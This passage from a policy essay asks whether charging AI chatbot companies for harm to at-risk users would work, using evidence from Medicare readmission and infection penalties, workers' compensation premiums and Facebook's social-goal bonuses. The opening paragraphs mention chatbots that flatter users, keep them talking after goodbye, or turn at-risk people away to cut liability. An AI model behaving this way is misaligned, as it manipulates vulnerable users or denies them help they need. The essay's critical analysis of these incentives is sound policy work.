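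A cheaper fix is to charge the company for how its chatbot behaves with people at risk, as the school's contract does. The company would then save less by turning those people away, especially if the auditor also counted each refusal to help as a failure.

#### Whether legal rules would do better

A rule works well when somebody can name the bad practice. A law could forbid a chatbot to keep people talking after they say goodbye. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by saying goodbye a few hundred times, without having to show that anyone was harmed. A ban also binds a firm that has no money to pay for harm. The twelve state laws on companion chatbots mostly take this approach.

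However, a company that has met every rule has no legal reason to go further, and its engineers usually know more than the legislature about which features cause harm. A ban on clinging farewells would remove one feature of the sticky design but leave the flattery. If the flattery caused most of the 450 extra harms, the ban would prevent few of them. A charge of $5,000 per harm would give the company a reason to find out which features were responsible.

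## Results from hospitals, workplaces and Facebook, where harm affected pay

American hospitals, employers that insure against workplace injuries, and Facebook's staff have all had some of their money depend on a measure of harm. Hospitals provide the most evidence, because researchers can study millions of billing records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people.

### Hospital readmissions

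Medicare pays a hospital for each stay, so a hospital that sends patients home too early can earn a second payment when they come back. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010 to discourage this, and penalties began in October 2012. The programme covers six conditions and procedures, including heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, according to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS counts an unplanned return within 30 days whatever the reason, even if the patient goes to a different hospital.

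The agency compares each hospital's readmission rate with the rate it expects for similar patients. A hospital with too many readmissions loses up to 3 per cent of its ordinary Medicare payments for the year, including those for patients with other conditions. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that Medicare is cutting payments to 2,334 hospitals, or 80 per cent of them, in the year that began on 1 October 2026.

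Medicare supplies about 35 per cent of hospitals' revenue, and their profit margins are around 4 per cent, according to *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021). The maximum penalty would therefore cost a typical hospital with revenue of $100 million about $1 million of its $4 million profit. Most penalties are far smaller. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS* puts the average for the previous year at about a third of 1 per cent of Medicare payments, which would cost the same hospital about $116,000.

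The hospital also loses income when it prevents a readmission. Suppose each readmission brings in $12,000 and adds $8,000 to the hospital's costs. Preventing 50 would reduce its profit by $200,000, so it would be better off paying the average penalty.

#### How much of the fall was real

Readmissions fell after 2010, but part of the fall came from changes in what hospitals recorded. A patient can spend a night on an ordinary ward while the hospital bills Medicare for an "observation stay", which counts as outpatient care. The programme doesn't count these stays, either as first visits or as returns. In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) used data on 8.9 million hospital stays to calculate the readmission rate with and without observation stays. The first figure in each cell is from before the law, and the second is from after the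 penalties began.

| | Official definition | Observation stays included |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia | 22.14% → 20.65% | 23.32% → 22.66% |
| Conditions without a penalty | 18.24% → 17.11% | 18.58% → 17.82% |
| Extra fall where penalties applied | 0.35 points | None |

The extra fall is about 40,000 hospital stays a year under the official definition, but it disappears if observation stays are counted too. This doesn't prove that hospitals were cheating, because other Medicare rules introduced in the same years also pushed them to record short stays as observation.

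The second distortion came from the adjustment for how ill the patients were. Researchers calculate an adjusted rate roughly as follows:

adjusted rate = long-run average rate × (actual rate / rate predicted from patients' diagnoses)

Suppose all three rates are 20 per cent. If hospitals start listing more diagnoses for the same patients, the predicted rate might rise to 22 per cent, and the adjusted rate would fall to 18.2 per cent even if no patient did better. In January 2011 Medicare began encouraging hospitals to use a billing format with room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. Ody, Msall and colleagues found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010. Two months later, 70 per cent listed eleven or more.

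When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses throughout, the extra fall in readmissions after the law shrank by 48 per cent. They attribute this to the billing format rather than to gaming. After they adjusted for different starting rates, readmissions also fell by about as much at hospitals exempt from the penalties as at those subject to them. They conclude that the programme either did nothing or had about half the effect that earlier studies claimed, spread across the whole hospital system. U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction* attributes 63 per cent of the reported reduction to the recording of diagnoses.

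Other researchers credit the penalty with a larger effect. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compared hospitals with different amounts at stake and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty. About half of the fall came from better care, and the rest from hospitals becoming choosier about which returning patients they admitted. MedPAC, an independent body that advises Congress on Medicare, also considers the programme a success, pointing out that readmissions fell from 16.7 per cent in 2010 to 15.6 per cent in 2016 even without adjustment for illness. It first reported the 2016 figure as 15.0 per cent because it had left out readmissions that happened after the end of the financial year.

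Ziedan and Kaestner estimated the programme's effect using the point at which penalties begin, and found little effect. They offer several reasons why hospitals might not respond. By one estimate only 11 per cent of readmissions are preventable, and two-thirds happen more than a week after discharge, when the hospital has less influence over the patient. Many hospitals could also predict whether they would be penalised, whatever they did. In the programme's first five years, Medicare penalised 53 per cent of hospitals every year and never penalised 11 per cent.

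The studies' estimates vary too much to settle on one figure, but they suggest that the penalty's effect was well below the reported fall. Even Gupta's result, the most favourable to the penalty, implies that much of the improvement came from turning patients away.

#### The dispute over heart failure deaths

Some of the patients whom hospitals turned away may have needed a bed. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared four equal periods over ten years. Between the two periods before the law, the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of going home rose by 0.27 percentage points. It rose by 0.49 points in the next period and by 0.52 points in the one after that. The extra deaths were mainly among people who were never readmitted, as would be expected if hospitals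 were refusing readmissions. The data included about 320,000 heart failure stays a year, so a quarter of a point is roughly 800 deaths a year.

But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase beyond the earlier trend. The two counts can differ if hospitals discharge dying patients sooner, because more of the deaths then happen after discharge. MedPAC found that hospitals were discharging more heart failure patients to hospices, which fits this explanation.

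*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, a separate study by Khera and colleagues, found that deaths after discharge were rising before the law and that the trend didn't change when the programme was announced or began. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that heart failure readmissions fell twice as much among black patients as among white patients at the same hospitals, but deaths rose only among the white patients. If refused readmissions were killing people, deaths would more likely have risen among the black patients.

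The evidence that the penalty caused deaths is therefore weak, though these studies can't rule out the possibility. The programme began everywhere at once, so researchers had no randomly chosen group of hospitals without it.

#### Hospitals with poorer patients

Poor patients are more likely to return to hospital for reasons the hospital doesn't control, such as bad housing or having no regular doctor. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* found that hospitals serving many poor patients reduced readmissions at least as much as others between 2013 and 2016, but Medicare penalised a larger share of them than of other hospitals every year.

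Since the 2019 financial year, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients who qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* estimates that in the first year this cut the share of hospitals penalised from 79 to 75 per cent, with the largest reduction among those with the poorest patients. By 2026 the average penalty was 0.33 per cent for hospitals with the highest share of Medicaid-eligible patients and 0.35 per cent for those with the lowest.

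Differences between patients that Medicare doesn't record still affect hospitals' penalties. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimate that correcting for them would move $284 million to $297 million in penalties between hospitals each year. Hospitals in areas where many people choose private Medicare plans would pay less, which would make sense if healthier people tend to choose those plans and leave sicker patients in the count. The 2027 penalties are the first to include patients with private plans.

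### Infections and injuries in hospital

A second Medicare scheme, which began in October 2014, covers harm that patients suffer during their hospital stay, such as infections after surgery. Medicare ranks hospitals and penalises the worst quarter, according to *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021). Each of those hospitals can lose 1 per cent of its ordinary Medicare payments, according to the Virginia Department of Health.

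This rule gives most hospitals little reason to improve. The $100 million hospital described earlier would lose $350,000 if it ranked just inside the worst quarter and nothing if it ranked just outside. The worst hospital loses the same 1 per cent, and halving its infections would save it nothing unless that moved it out of the worst quarter. If every hospital halved its infections, Medicare would still penalise a quarter of them.

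Early evaluations reported fewer of these harms, but later ones don't attribute the reduction to the penalty. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) found no detectable effect on infections after two kinds of operation. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* summarises a study of 618 hospitals that found no link between the penalties and improvement in four kinds of infection.

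The burden was again uneven. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) found that major teaching hospitals that serve many poor patients were twice as likely to receive the penalty as hospitals that neither teach nor serve many poor patients. Medicare has also changed its scoring often, so a hospital's penalty can change even if its care doesn't.

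### Injuries at work

Most American employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of employees who get hurt at work. For all but the smallest firms, the insurer adjusts the premium to the firm's past claims, a practice known as experience rating. In simplified form,

premium = standard premium × [1 + w × (actual claims / expected claims − 1)]

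Here w is the weight the insurer gives to the firm's own record. Larger firms get a larger weight because chance has less influence on their totals. The invented example below assumes that a claim affects premiums for three years, and shows what one $9,000 claim costs two firms whose other claims match expectations.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard premium per year | $100,000 | $1 million |
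| Expected claims over three years | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| Weight on its own record | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Extra premium over three years | $3,000 | $12,000 |

The large firm saves $12,000 by preventing the injury, but it saves the same amount if the injured worker never makes a claim. A manager might put a guard on a dangerous machine, or offer a bonus to any team that goes a year without a claim. Increasing w strengthens both incentives.

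The evidence on real safety gains is mixed. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of earlier research, cites one review that found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries and another that found that financial incentives from insurers do. The paper's own search found no clear evidence, but it missed some of the studies in those two reviews. Any study that relies on claims would also count unreported injuries as prevented. Deaths and severe injuries would be a better measure because they are hard to hide, but they are too rare to use at most individual firms.

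Employers and workers sometimes keep injuries out of the records. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on a survey of health professionals who treat workplace injuries. More than a third said they had been pressured to give a patient too little treatment so that the employer wouldn't have to record the injury. Those surveyed, and others the auditors interviewed, suggested several motives, including employers' fear of higher compensation costs. The survey can't show how many injuries went unrecorded, or how many of those would have been recorded under a flat premium.

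Experience rating could also encourage firms to help people back to work. A Dutch reform made employers' costs depend on how many of their temporary workers went on long-term sick leave. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* estimates that this raised the share of these workers whose employers adapted their work by about 6 percentage points, from around 30 per cent, but the sample was too small to distinguish that rise from chance.

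### Facebook's bonuses

In February 2019 Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's nearly 36,000 employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress against problems such as misinformation and hate speech. *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that the previous formula had six factors, including growth in users and in how much they shared. The new formula had four goals: progress on major social issues, new products that improve people's lives, support for businesses that use Facebook, and better communication about the company.

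According to Entrepreneur, the bonus depended on an employee's earnings, their individual target, their own performance and the company's performance. The new goals affected only the last of these. Suppose the four are multiplied together and an employee earns $150,000 with a 10 per cent target. If the board marked the company's performance down from 100 to 90 per cent because of hate speech, that employee would lose $1,500. But one engineer among 36,000 could do almost nothing to change the company's score, and a manager could still use the individual score to reward that engineer for raising usage.

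Facebook gave the social goal no fixed weight and published no formula for measuring it, leaving the decision to a committee of the board. The chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Lev-Ram, "This is going to be our first time figuring this out." He said the company tracked figures such as the number of fake accounts it removed each day. That number rises when Facebook gets better at finding fake accounts and also when people create more of them, so it would be a poor basis for a bonus.

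Facebook announced the criteria for the first half of 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to link employee bonuses to progress on social issues*. It is unclear how long they lasted, and there seems to be no public evidence that they reduced any harm. The rising milestones for Instagram use that jurors saw in 2026 suggest that the company kept measuring its success by usage, although Zuckerberg disputed that reading.

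### How the schemes compare

| | Who counts the harm | How the count can fall without less harm | Money at stake | Is volume still rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | Medicare, from hospitals' bills | Observation stays, refusing patients | Up to 3% of ordinary Medicare payments, usually under 1% | Yes, Medicare pays for the second stay |
| Harm in hospital | Medicare, partly from hospitals' own reports | Fewer tests or reports of infection | 1% for the worst quarter, otherwise nothing | Yes |
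| Injuries at work | Insurer, from claims | Workers don't claim | Grows with the firm's size | Yes, through sales |
| Facebook bonuses | A committee of Facebook's board | The committee can redefine progress | No fixed amount | Yes, through advertising |

Medicare doesn't owe the penalty, so it has no reason to want a low count, but it still depends on records that hospitals create. An independent counter is only a partial answer for AI. If a state charged a chatbot company for crises on its companion app, the company could move the same conversations to a general assistant that the law didn't cover, much as observation stays took patients out of the readmission count. Both cases need a broad definition. Sabbatini and colleagues found the effect of observation stays by counting every hospital stay, whatever the hospital called it.

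A larger financial incentive doesn't guarantee a larger response. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals with more Medicare patients, which had more to lose, didn't reduce readmissions more than others. MedPAC thinks the incentive to prevent readmissions is already too strong compared with the incentives to keep patients alive and satisfied. It has proposed a single programme that would score readmissions together with deaths, spending, patients' experience and harm in hospital. Scoring all of these follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to avoid rewarding one task heavily while neglecting others. The targets would be fixed in advance, so every hospital could escape the penalty by improving.

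An AI company may be better able than a hospital to reduce the harm it is charged for. A hospital has little control over a patient's life three weeks after discharge, and researchers have found no single practice that reliably prevents readmissions. A chatbot company controls every reply, and it can test a less flattering version on a random half of its users before releasing it to everyone. The weak results from hospitals may therefore understate how much a charge could reduce harms that come from a chatbot's design. They are a better guide to harms such as suicidal crises, where much of the cause lies outside the product.
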